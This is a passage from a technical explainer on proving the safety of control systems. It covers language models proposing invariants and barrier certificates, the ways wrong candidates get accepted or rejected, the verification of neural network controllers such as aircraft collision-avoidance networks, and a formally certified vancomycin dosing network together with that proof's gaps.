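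This works well as long as the unknown coefficients are never multiplied together. But ensuring that B falls wherever B = 0 usually requires another unknown polynomial, λ. The rate at which B falls, plus λB, minus a small positive constant, must be a sum of squares. Where B = 0, the λB term vanishes, so B must fall there. Since λ and B are both unknown, their product makes the problem much harder.

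A language model can remove this difficulty by supplying B, so that only λ is unknown. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a model to do this. They report that it was several orders of magnitude faster than conventional numerical methods and did better than the leading neural network built for the task. An optimiser must still find λ, so rounding errors need the same care as before.

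Sum-of-squares searches also require more computation as systems grow. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 495 in eight. The search covers only functions of the form chosen in advance. One of Cao and colleagues' stability tasks comes from a paper proving that the system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so raising the degree would never help. A language model can propose other kinds of formula.

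Other tools train a small neural network to serve as the certificate B. They train it on sample states, use a solver to search for a state where it violates a condition, add that state to the samples and train again. Using a network as B is different from certifying a controller that is a network.

Cao and colleagues ran five existing tools on the systems that each one supports, 51 in all, with the same time limit as LLM2Cert:

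| Tool | Systems it supports | Solved by the tool | Solved by LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with an SMT solver | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Fossil 2.0 (neural certificate, SMT solver) | 49 | 8 | 38 |
| Neural certificate, checked with bounds on the network | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| SynNLF (polynomial network, sum-of-squares check) | 8 | 7 | 8 |
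| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 40 |

These counts use each tool's own conditions, which are sometimes looser than LLM2Cert's. LLM2Cert solved 23 systems that no other tool solved, and 17 that at least one other tool also solved. Conventional tools found certificates for two systems that LLM2Cert did not solve, and no method solved the remaining nine. Since running a conventional tool takes few resources, it makes sense to try both.

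The five tools in the comparison don't include a standard sum-of-squares search. SynNLF uses sums of squares, but only to check a polynomial that a network has learned. The language model may also have seen some of the published systems in training, possibly with their certificates. LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 systems from the literature but only 8 of the 14 new ones. Memorisation could explain the difference, but the new systems were also harder, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

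Some conventional tools compute every state that the system can reach within a limited time, instead of looking for an invariant. At a 2025 competition for such tools, a predator-prey benchmark required results for 3.64 units of time. The proof for the forest department has no time limit and holds for all values of the constants that meet its assumptions. But it depends on a strategy that stops the populations from changing, and constant populations are much easier to reason about than the cycles in the benchmark.

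### What the controllers were

None of these results certifies a large trained network. In BarrierBench and LLM2Cert, when a problem needed a controller, the language model wrote one as a formula together with the certificate. LLM2Cert's prompt recommends trying constant or linear controllers first. The model could therefore pick a controller that made the proof easy, as it did with the two fractions in the running example. This isn't possible when certifying a trained network, because the controller is already fixed.

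The controller in LLM2Cert's collection that most resembles a learned one is for a pendulum. Like a single artificial neuron, it computes a weighted sum of the angle and the speed and passes it through a smooth function that limits the sum's size. The formula comes from a paper on neural control, but Cao and colleagues do not report whether LLM2Cert verified the pendulum system.

The controllers in Kabra and colleagues' study are mostly strategies, such as "top up to the balance point". The researchers also had GPT-5 produce control envelopes, which describe all the actions allowed in each state. GPT-5 received a partly specified game and a plain-English description of the kind of solution to aim for, and also had to work out the missing assumptions. It succeeded on four of the five systems, each for less than $6. A control envelope is a promising target for a learned controller, because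 its proof also covers any network that always chooses an allowed action. But Kabra and colleagues did not check any network against their envelopes.

One of their proofs would still apply if the controller were a neural network. The controller switches a chemical reaction on and off, and the temperature must stay below a limit. The reaction uses up an ingredient A at k_A times some rate and raises the temperature at k_T times the same rate, so the quantity k_A × temperature + k_T × A never changes, whatever the controller does. If there is little enough of A at the start, it runs out before the reactor gets too hot. The proof holds for every sequence of switching, so the network could have any weights. Few physical systems stay safe whatever the controller does. A car, for example, will hit the lorry if its controller never brakes.

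A limited search of research preprints up to December 2026 found no work that proves a trained network satisfies an invariant proposed by a language model. Existing work covers the proposal and the proof separately. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes "step-wise" methods, which test whether a trained network picks an unsafe action in a given state but do not consider what happens afterwards. An invariant could account for those later effects by defining which actions count as unsafe.

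If a trained network replaced the two fractions in the running example, the obligations about the starting and unsafe states would stay the same, because they don't mention the controller. The difficulty would lie in the other two, which would contain every weight in the network. The SMT solvers could not settle one of these, the obligation about the edge of the disc, even when the controller was two short fractions.

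## What happens when a proposed invariant is wrong

Wrong invariants are a normal part of this process. They take up time, but they cannot get an unsafe system certified as long as the checker is sound and nobody changes the proof obligations.

*Quokka* proves that a wrong guess cannot make its two-query test count a false target as proved, assuming only that its verifier is right whenever it reports "proved" or "refuted". The test counts the target as proved only if the verifier proves both the guess and that the target holds when the guess is assumed. Since the guess is then true on every run, the assumption excludes no runs, and the target holds on all of them.

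A proposed invariant also has to leave the program unchanged. Quokka inserts each one into the C code, where "x = 3" sets x to 3 instead of testing whether x is 3. The verifier would then analyse a different program, so Quokka rejects any proposed invariant that contains an assignment or an increment.

Bugs such as Lean's Collatz bug can make a checker unsound. Even a checker without bugs can accept a wrong invariant if a person or script accidentally changes the obligations it checks.

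### A safe system with wrong candidates

The small discrete-time system from BarrierBench is known to be safe, so any rejection is caused by a flaw in the candidate invariant. Each step turns (x₁, x₂) into (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The starting states have x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. The unsafe states have x₁ between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.

The language model's certificate describes the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ c, with c = 0.5. No step leaves such a disc for any value of c, but the other two conditions limit which values work. With c = 0.4, the disc excludes the starting corner (0.4, 0.55), so the proof would not cover a run that starts there. The disc includes the unsafe corner (0.45, 0.6) if c = 0.6, so staying inside it no longer guarantees safety.

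A model might instead propose the half-plane where x₂ is at most 0.58. It contains every starting state and no unsafe one, but it isn't inductive, because the state (100, 0) is inside and steps to (0, 1), which is outside. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. When the system begins in a starting state, it never gets near (100, 0), because both coordinates are within 0.0055 of zero after one step and keep shrinking.

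Adding the bound x₁ ≤ 1 excludes (100, 0), but the solver can then return (0, −200), which steps to (2, 0). Adding x₂ ≥ −1 excludes that state, but the solver can then return (−200, 0), which steps to (0, −2). Adding x₁ ≥ −1 makes the candidate a box, and every state in the box steps to one within 0.01 of zero in both coordinates. The box is therefore inductive and proves the system safe. None of its four bounds is inductive alone because each depends on another in a cycle, so they have to be proved together, as in Bradley's loop.

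K-induction can also prove the half-plane without adding any bounds. It assumes that the last k states all satisfy the candidate, while the usual step condition assumes this only of the current state. The state (100, 0) can only come from (0, −10,000), which can only come from (−1,000,000, 0). All three are in the half-plane, so the condition fails for k = 3. But the state before them is (0, 100,000,000), which is outside. The same happens with every other state that steps out of the half-plane, so the condition holds for k = 4. The proof also requires the first four states of every run to be in the half-plane, and they are.

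A checker can even reject a valid invariant. For example, let B = x₁² + (x₂ + 0.2)² − 0.8. The disc where B ≤ 0 contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones and is inductive. But B rises from −0.8 at the disc's centre, (0, −0.2), to about −0.76 one step later. In BarrierBench, Taheri and colleagues require that B never increases, so their check rejects this B although the system stays well inside the disc. The discrete-time condition that Cao and colleagues use requires only that each step from inside the region ends inside it, so their check would accept B. Both conditions are sound, but the one in BarrierBench is stricter than necessary.

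### What each verdict means

| Verdict | What to return to the generator | Why the controller may still be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Real counterexample: a starting state outside the candidate | The state, with a request for a larger set | The run from that state may be safe, even though the candidate doesn't cover it. |
| Real counterexample: an unsafe state inside the candidate | The state, with a request for a set that excludes it | The system may never reach that state. |
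| Counterexample to induction | The state and the one it leads to, with a request for the missing condition | The system may never reach the first state. |
| Timeout | The obligation that timed out, with a request for a simpler formula, but only after trying more time and another tool | The solver has found nothing wrong. |
| "δ-sat" (a solution to a slightly loosened query) | The solver's point if it breaks the exact condition, and otherwise a request for more margin | The exact query may have no solution. |

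Only a run from a starting state to an unsafe one shows that the controller is unsafe under the model. If someone finds such a run, looking for an invariant is pointless because none exists.

LLM2Cert independently recomputes each reported counterexample before using it as a reason to change the certificate. It also does this when the language model is writing a Lean proof and concludes that the statement is false. The model must then give a counterexample in exact fractions, and if the calculation doesn't confirm it, LLM2Cert prompts the model to continue the proof.

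It helps to be selective about what goes back to the generator. Akhond and colleagues found that GPT-4o repaired more invariants when the prompt included the values that broke them. But when the prompt included failed invariants from similar problems, with the reasons they failed, GPT-4o solved 34 per cent of the problems, compared with 40 per cent without examples. An invariant can be wrong in so many ways that ruling out a few does little to help find a correct one. Newer models may make better use of such examples.

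### Counterexamples to induction in practice

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to induction to verify processor designs. GPT-5.2 reads the design and a counterexample, then writes extra conditions called helpers.

One example is a circuit that adds three numbers, a, b and c, in two different orders. In the first clock cycle it stores a + b and c on one side, and a + c and b on the other. In the second cycle it adds the two stored numbers on each side. The goal is to prove that the two results are always equal. This is true but not inductive, because the solver can choose stored numbers whose sums differ, although the circuit would never store them. The proof also needs the invariant that the two stored numbers on one side have the same sum as the two on the other. A person sees this at once, but a conventional tool that works bit by bit may need a number of conditions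 that grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

CIll first spends 15 seconds looking for a real run that violates a helper. If it finds one, the helper is false, and adding conditions cannot make it hold. Otherwise, it tests whether the helpers and the goal are inductive together, and uses conventional tools to try to fill any gaps before it asks the model.

If a counterexample to induction remains, CIll removes the irrelevant values from it. The model can then tighten an existing helper or add a new one to exclude the first state, or loosen an existing helper to include the state that follows. Loosening the half-plane would not have worked, because a limit high enough to include (0, 1) would also include all the unsafe states. After each repair, a quick query confirms that the change rules out the old counterexample.

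The model may not change the design, alter the original goal, or add assumptions, and a run that breaks these rules counts as a failure.

Su and colleagues started with 222 checks on three processors. Conventional tools left 76 unsolved after five hours, and CIll solved 43 of these, including one after its time limit. The checks replace multiplication and division with simpler operations, so the proofs cover how the processors handle those instructions but not the arithmetic itself.

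The other 33 checks all concern a processor that handles numbers one bit at a time. A real violation there can take almost 100 clock cycles to appear, and the initial search often doesn't reach that far. False helpers can then survive the search, and the model may keep trying to make them inductive.

### Timeouts and δ-sat

A timeout may have little to do with whether the guess is right. *Quokka* reports an inspection of 50 timeouts by hand:

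- 23 guesses repeated the target or nearly did, so they gave the verifier no help.
- 9 were true but trivial.
- 7 were wrong.
- 5 were strong invariants that the verifier still couldn't handle in time.
- 6 were correct invariants of programs whose target was false.

Timeouts matter most to a certifier because they can hide an unsafe system. It's therefore worth searching for crashes alongside the search for an invariant.

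Raising Quokka's time limit from 500 to 1,200 seconds increased the number of programs it solved from 710 to 761, but raising it to 1,800 seconds added only two more. Beyond that, a different tool or a different proposed invariant is more likely to help than more time.

The solver dReal loosens the conditions in a query by a small amount δ before it searches for a solution. Cao and colleagues set δ to 0.001. If the loosened query has no solution, the exact one has none either, so a certifier can still trust an "unsat" result.

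Suppose dReal checks whether the disc with c = 0.463 misses a starting state. The exact query, for a starting state with x₁² + x₂² above 0.463, has no solution because the maximum is 0.4625. The loosened query only requires a sum above 0.462, which the corner (0.4, 0.55) satisfies. So dReal can return "δ-sat" for this valid disc, just as it would for the invalid one with c = 0.4. Calculating the sum at the corner exactly distinguishes the two cases. Choosing c = 0.5 avoids the problem because it leaves a margin of 0.0375, far more than δ.

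Among the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert verified, the solvers had timed out on 13 obligations and returned "δ-sat" on 8. The language model later proved all 21 in Lean. These obligations come only from successful certificates, so they don't show how often such obligations are true in general. But treating a timeout or a "δ-sat" result as a refutation would have rejected valid certificates.

Sometimes no formula leaves a margin. To prove that a system returns to a resting point, a Lyapunov function has to decrease everywhere except at that point, where its rate of change is zero. The rate is also nearly zero close to the point, so a check that loosens the condition for a violation by any fixed amount will report one there, even if the function is valid. This is one reason some tools exclude a small region around the resting point.

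### How a wrong candidate gets accepted

A sound checker accepts a wrong proposed invariant only when the problem it is given is easier than the one that matters. This can happen in several ways, most of which seem reasonable at the time.

One unsound way to repair a failed invariant is to turn part of it into an assumption. If the bounds on x₁ and x₂ are part of the candidate invariant, the checker has to prove them. Adding them to the model as assumptions also excludes the state (100, 0), but then nobody has shown that the system respects the bounds. These bounds happen to hold in this system. But assuming that x₂ never exceeds 0.58 would remove all the unsafe states from the model, and every controller would then pass.

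A similar mistake is to read one successful check as a complete proof. Li and colleagues point out that Frama-C checks each obligation separately and assumes its premises, whether or not it has proved them. It can therefore mark the final assertion as proved using a false invariant. The candidate invariant passes only if Frama-C proves every obligation.

A checker can also accept a wrong candidate when the system's equations have been approximated. Suppose x changes at the rate −sin x, starts between −4 and 4, and is unsafe from 5 upwards. Since sin x is close to x when x is small, someone replaces it with x. The rate becomes −x, which always moves x towards zero, and B = x² − 16 meets all the conditions for a barrier certificate. But sin 4 is about −0.76, so the real system moves upwards from 4, passes 5 and approaches 6.28.

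An error bound would have prevented this. The standard bound on the difference between sin x and x is |x|³/6, which is about 10.7 at x = 4. That is more than the inward rate of 4, so the proof would have failed. An approximation that is always too low or always too high can also be sound. LLM2Cert's Lean proof for the system with the cosine uses a library theorem that cos x is never below 1 − x²/2. BarrierBench's procedure had checked an earlier version of that system with a polynomial in place of the cosine.

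A check that leaves out a region around the resting point can miss a failure there. Suppose x changes at the rate 0.01x − x³, and the claim is that x returns to zero. The function x² falls whenever x is more than 0.1 from zero, so a check that ignores everything within 0.2 of zero succeeds. But within 0.1 of zero, x moves away from zero toward 0.1 or −0.1. Cao and colleagues list the regions that earlier work left out. Fossil 2.0's example leaves out a region of radius 0.01, and one pendulum proof leaves out a region of radius 0.4 from a region of radius 4.

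The excluded region matters less for safety in continuous time, because the barrier condition applies only on the edge of the invariant and the region is usually well inside. In discrete time, the system could jump from the excluded region straight out of the invariant. Cao and colleagues' safety theorem covers a run only while it stays in the chosen state space, so it doesn't rule out a run that leaves this space and later returns to an unsafe state.

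Finally, people can mistake sampling for proof. The disc with c = 0.46 is wrong, but it leaves out only a sliver of the starting states near the corner (0.4, 0.55), about one part in 38,000 of their area. BarrierBench tests 1,500 starting states. If these are drawn uniformly at random, there is a 96 per cent chance that none falls in the sliver. Sampling is useful for discarding bad candidates before the solver runs, and both BarrierBench and LLM2Cert use it only for that.

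### Rechecking other tools' certificates

The five conventional tools in Cao and colleagues' comparison had verified 19 of 51 systems by their own criteria, some of which allowed tolerances or excluded regions. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the certificates under the exact conditions, 11 of the 19 systems still had a valid one.

Two tools had solved the same system, so there were 20 certificates in all:

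| Tool | Accepted on its own terms | Passed the exact check | Inconclusive (δ-sat) | Failed the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil 2.0 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Neural certificate, checked with bounds on the network | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The fifth tool, a polynomial search, had not verified any systems.

The recheck shows that eight certificates don't yet support the exact claim, so a certifier shouldn't accept them as they are, but it doesn't prove them false. Four are inconclusive because dReal found solutions only to loosened queries. The other four failed, and all of them come from SynNLF, which tests its polynomials with sums of squares in floating-point arithmetic. A polynomial can be positive everywhere without being a sum of squares, so failing this test doesn't prove that a certificate is wrong.

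LLM2Cert found its own certificates for 17 of the 19 systems under the exact conditions, so at least six of the eight that lost their certificates have a valid one. Where the task included choosing a controller, that certificate may be for a different controller.

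## Proving that a trained network keeps to the invariant

A certifier has to prove that, from every state in the invariant, the actions of a trained network with fixed weights keep the plant inside the invariant.

There are two main ways to prove that a trained network keeps to the invariant. One is to prove a control envelope safe without mentioning the network, then show that the network always picks an action within the envelope. The other is to put the network and the plant's equations into a single calculation and check the barrier condition directly.

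### A car with one neuron

Suppose a car moves along a line and its position p must stay positive. A network with one ReLU neuron, which replaces negative values with zero, takes p as input and sets the velocity to 1 − 0.5 × max(0, p). For positive p the velocity is therefore 1 − 0.5p, and the car keeps that velocity until the network runs again, at most T seconds later.

The first step is to prove a control envelope, a rule that keeps the invariant true for any controller that follows it. Here the invariant is "p is positive", where p is the car's position. If the car starts at a positive p and a controller picks velocity v, the car is at p + tv after t seconds. It moves steadily from p to p + Tv, so if both ends are positive, every position in between is too. Any controller that always picks a v with p + Tv > 0 therefore keeps the car's position positive forever. That condition on v is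 the envelope, and its proof doesn't depend on any network.

The network keeps to the envelope if p + T(1 − 0.5p) is positive for every positive p. Whether it does depends on T:

- With T = 1 the expression is 1 + 0.5p, which is always positive. The network is safe from any positive start.
- With T = 3 it is 3 − 0.5p, which is positive only when p is below 6. At p = 8 the network picks a velocity of −3, and three seconds later the car is at −1.

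If the car can start at 8, this is a real crash. If it always starts between 0 and 6, the state p = 8 is only a counterexample to induction, and the narrower invariant 0 < p < 6 excludes it. From any p in this interval, the car's position after three seconds is 3 − 0.5p, which lies between 0 and 3. The car stays between p and that position on the way, so it never leaves the interval. The invariant leaves out its endpoints because a car at exactly 6 reaches 0.

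The same argument works for any T above 2 and up to 4, with an upper limit of 2T/(T − 2). When T is more than 4 seconds, the car overshoots its resting point at p = 2 by more each time. With T = 5, for example, a car at 1 goes to 3.5 and then to −0.25, and the only safe starting point is 2. The weights are the same in all these cases, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the network alone.

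### VerSAILLE

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turn this reasoning into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from an envelope and an invariant that someone has proved safe, usually in KeYmaera X. An existing technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula for the actions it allows in each state. A network verifier then searches, in a single query, for a state inside the invariant where the formula does not allow the network's action.

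Their theorem is that if a sound verifier returns "unsat", the system stays safe indefinitely when the network replaces the envelope. The proof is by induction on the number of times the network has run. The starting state is in the invariant. Whenever the network runs in a state inside the invariant, "unsat" guarantees that the envelope allows its action. The envelope's own proof already covers whatever the plant does next and shows that the next state is also inside the invariant.

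The query contains no differential equations, so a tool that only relates a network's inputs to its outputs can answer a question about the closed loop. The ten standard ACAS Xu properties were not derived from an invariant, so proving them does not by itself prove anything about the closed loop.

The main example in the study is the braking car again, following a vehicle that drives at constant speed. If d is the gap and v the speed at which it closes, the invariant is that d is positive and v² ≤ 2bd. Full braking is always allowed. Any other acceleration a is allowed only if the car will still be able to stop when the network next runs:

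(v + aT)² < 2b(d − vT − aT²/2).

A further condition rules out collisions between readings. Without it, the gap computed from the equations could drop below zero and recover before the next reading.

Ordinary network verifiers can't handle this query. They accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form, while this one has squares, products of inputs and outputs, and several alternatives joined by "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool called N³V, which works in four steps:

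1. It adds straight-line approximations on both sides of every curved limit.
2. It cuts the input space into regions that don't overlap, so that each region needs one ordinary query.
3. An existing verifier, nnenum, searches each region for violations of the straight limits.
4. Around each violation there is an area where the network acts as a single linear formula. An SMT solver checks the exact curved limit there, and its problem is small because it involves that formula instead of the whole network.

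The last step removes the false alarms that the straight lines cause, so in principle N³V always ends with either a proof or a complete list of the regions that contain real counterexamples. The second step keeps the work manageable. For one aircraft network, handling each combination of conditions separately could have produced 39 trillion cases, but N³V needed about 19,000 queries.

N³V found that one car-following network with 256 ReLUs chose unsafe actions, some of which led to crashes, for about 3 per cent of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the bad regions. The new network was safe except at very small gaps, where a simple emergency brake could take over. They didn't have to redo the proof about the plant, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. They also gave the query for the retrained network to six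 general-purpose solvers. None settled it, and three were still running after 12 hours.

The car in this benchmark is unrealistic because its braking deceleration is 100, which would be about ten times the acceleration due to gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

A proof is worth the effort because test runs can miss rare failures. In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. These actions cause trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

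### The aircraft results

The hardest test used networks for a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from an earlier proof about the system's design and checked every case in which the intruder aircraft flies level.

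| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | None |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 |
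| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network changes that advice to a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

The two proofs cover only level intruders and leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory. For intruders that climb or descend, even a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. Each advisory also determines which network makes the next decision, so an aircraft can switch from a network proved safe to a faulty one. The system as a whole is therefore unsafe even against level intruders.

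The proof for "do not climb" also needed N³V's exact final step, since the straight-line approximations alone left false alarms.

These networks have 270 ReLUs each, the most that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Earlier proofs that hold for unlimited time had handled only about 30 neurons in similar settings. Other verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny parts of the input space, such as small changes to a single image. Those larger figures don't apply here because a controller's invariant covers most of the states in which it will ever operate. The method used by Teuber and colleagues also works for other plants. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies it to highway driving.

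### One step of bound propagation

VerSAILLE needs an envelope, and many systems have no known one. For those systems, a certifier can instead check the barrier condition over the network and plant together. The usual tool is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a calculation's result that hold for every input in a box, and splits the box if the limits are too loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this for any calculation built from simple operations, including network layers, products and sines.

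A second neuron in the car's network is enough to show how a step works. Let r = max(0, p − 4), and let the velocity be 1 − 0.5p + 0.5r for positive p. Beyond p = 4 the two terms balance, so the car never moves backwards faster than 1. With T = 3, its next position is

p + 3(1 − 0.5p + 0.5r) = 3 − 0.5p + 1.5r.

The task is to prove that this is positive for every p between 2 and 6.

The crudest method works out a range for each quantity in turn. Here r lies between 0 and 2, so the velocity lies between −2 and 1 and the next position between −4 and 9. This range is too wide to prove that the network keeps to the invariant, because the method pairs the smallest p with the fastest backward velocity even though the two never occur together.

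Bound propagation keeps each quantity as a formula in p, which preserves the connection. The difficulty is r, because its graph has a kink at p = 4. But r is never below the straight line s(p − 4), for any slope s from 0 to 1. Putting that line in place of r gives a lower limit for the next position of 3 − 0.5p + 1.5s(p − 4), and its usefulness depends on the slope:

- With s = 0 the limit falls to 0 at p = 6, which just misses.
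- With s = 1 it falls to −1 at p = 2.
- With s = ⅓ the terms in p cancel and the limit is 1 everywhere, which proves the condition.

The true minimum is also 1, at p = 4, so no better limit exists. If no slope had worked, the verifier could have split the box at p = 4, because r is a straight line on each half and the limits there are exact.

A real network has hundreds of such kinks. The verifier works backwards through the layers and replaces each kink with suitable lines. One pass needs about as much computation as one training step, and a graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier usually searches for a counterexample first. If it runs out of time, it reports the result as unknown.

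To check a barrier condition, Li and colleagues take a box around the invariant, because the verifier accepts only boxes and the invariant is rarely one. They then verify the statement "either the state is outside the invariant or the condition holds". For the braking car, being outside the invariant would mean v² > 2bd. Requiring the condition everywhere in the box would usually fail, because the box includes states from which the car cannot brake in time. In continuous time the condition also involves the rate of change of B, so the verifier has to bound the slopes of B as well as its values.

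In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) point out a problem specific to discrete time. They consider systems where the closed loop and B are both ReLU networks, so B at the next state is a larger ReLU network. A trained B may be at or below zero in several separate areas, some of them unsafe. A system that moves in steps can jump from one area to another without landing where B is positive. The certifier must therefore pick out a safe area and prove both that B stays at or below zero and that no step from the safe area ends in another one.

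### How far the joint check scales

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) tests the method in continuous time on six systems, with a neural network as B. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card, and the paper compares the results with those from the SMT solver dReal where possible.

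| Neurons in each hidden layer of B | Time with bound propagation | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 seconds | 1,432 | 11 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 seconds | 3,554 | 30 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 25 seconds | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 2.4 minutes | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 seconds | 4,608 | No comparison |
| 64, 64 | 36 minutes | 3,026,098 | No comparison |

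The slowest case had a quarter as many neurons as the largest network, so the size of B did not make it slow. Most of the splitting happened where B or the barrier condition was close to zero, because loose limits on a value near zero can't establish its sign. The number of state variables also matters, because halving every side of a box gives 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions but 256 in eight.

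These results are about neural certificates, not trained controllers. For systems with a control input, Vertovec and colleagues prove that some permitted input would keep the system inside the region, but a trained controller might choose a different input. Certifying the controller would require putting its output into the condition, which adds a second network to the calculation.

Training can make the check easier. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes verification part of training by propagating whole sets of states, instead of alternating between training B and verifying it.

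Much larger systems can be certified if they are monotone, which means that raising any variable now never lowers any variable at the next step. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify a monotone oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a monotone traffic network with 1,000. The method also requires that raising a variable in an unsafe state never makes it safe, as with long queues on a road network. The worst state in a box is then its top corner, so a few queries to a simulator can replace a search of the interior. A car that brakes harder as the gap closes isn't monotone, because being closer now makes it slower later. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their results for the two networks don't show how well that would work for a car.

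In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle for ordinary closed loops. Exact solvers don't scale to large networks, and faster propagation methods lose too much precision. Their algorithm is meant to combine the two approaches by splitting on individual neurons while tightening its approximation of the plant. They report a significant improvement, but say that leading solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics that autonomous machines need.

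### A certified dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of the plant and proves a theorem about one network in the proof assistant Rocq. The plant is a patient, and the network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, while too little may fail to cure the infection. Every 12 hours the network takes in the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and sets the next dose. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and was trained on a simulation of 50 patients treated according to fixed rules.

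The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit. In the model, a dose D adds the following to the concentration t hours later:

D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose D, so it equals mD, where m is a fixed number for each patient.

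Sirman and colleagues worked out the invariant by hand. The concentration is at most the limit whenever a dose is due, and the network preserves this if

current concentration + m × dose ≤ limit.

For instance, if the limit is 20, the concentration is 8 and each 100 milligrams adds at most 1.5, the network may give up to 800 milligrams.

The proof assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one is due. From then on, the earlier doses together contribute at most the concentration at that moment, and the new dose adds at most m times its size. The total stays within the limit until the following dose, and induction on the number of doses extends this result to a treatment of any length.

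The formula for m contains exponentials and a logarithm, but m is a constant for any given patient. The condition on the network is therefore linear, and the network verifier Marabou can check it. The specification language Vehicle generates both the Marabou queries and the matching Rocq statements from one file, which keeps them consistent. The exponentials are replaced by upper and lower estimates, which someone has to prove correct in Rocq. Each estimate must also be used in the right place. The explanation in *Vancomycert* swaps the two cases, but the specification file has them right.

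Another change was needed because Marabou can't work with strict inequalities. The specification therefore demands a total strictly below the limit, which even a zero dose can't achieve for a patient already at the limit. In the top 1 per cent of the range, the specification instead asks for a dose below a small threshold, which the proof treats as zero. A real pump would also have to treat such a dose as zero.

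The Rocq theorem holds for any dosing function that meets the condition and never gives a negative dose. Rocq's kernel checks the whole argument about how doses add up, but the two facts about the network are axioms. Marabou and Vehicle are therefore part of the trusted base. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to replace the axioms with proofs that Rocq can check.

### Where the dosing proof stops

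The theorem rules out an overdose in the model, but it doesn't show that the patient gets enough of the drug. A network that always gave a negligible dose would also pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, even in simulation, because they only wanted to show that a network could meet the specification.

The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. Doctors normally give vancomycin through a vein for severe infections and use the oral form mainly for gut infections, because very little of it passes from the gut into the blood. The same dose given quickly into a vein would peak higher than the formula predicts for a fully absorbed oral dose, since the body has had less time to remove the drug. A network certified with the oral formula could therefore overdose a patient on a drip. The method would still work with a new formula for the peak,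 which would give a new m, but the network would have to be certified again.

The theorem itself has a smaller gap. Its total includes the doses given during treatment but not any drug already in the blood at the start. If a patient begins at 15 and the first dose adds 5, the true concentration could come close to 20 while the theorem's total never exceeds 5. This looks easy to repair, because leftover drug that is only declining behaves like an earlier dose past its peak, and the same argument covers it.

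In the model, the body removes the drug in proportion to its concentration, so the separate contributions add up exactly. Sirman and colleagues call their total an over-estimate because the body removes the drug faster at higher concentrations, but the model already accounts for this. The total therefore contains no hidden safety margin to absorb errors in kₐ, kₑ or V.

Finally, Marabou checks only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The simulation that produced the training data keeps both values within set limits, but a real patient can have a fever of 40.5 degrees, and the proof would not cover the network's next dose for that patient.

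### What a language model could supply

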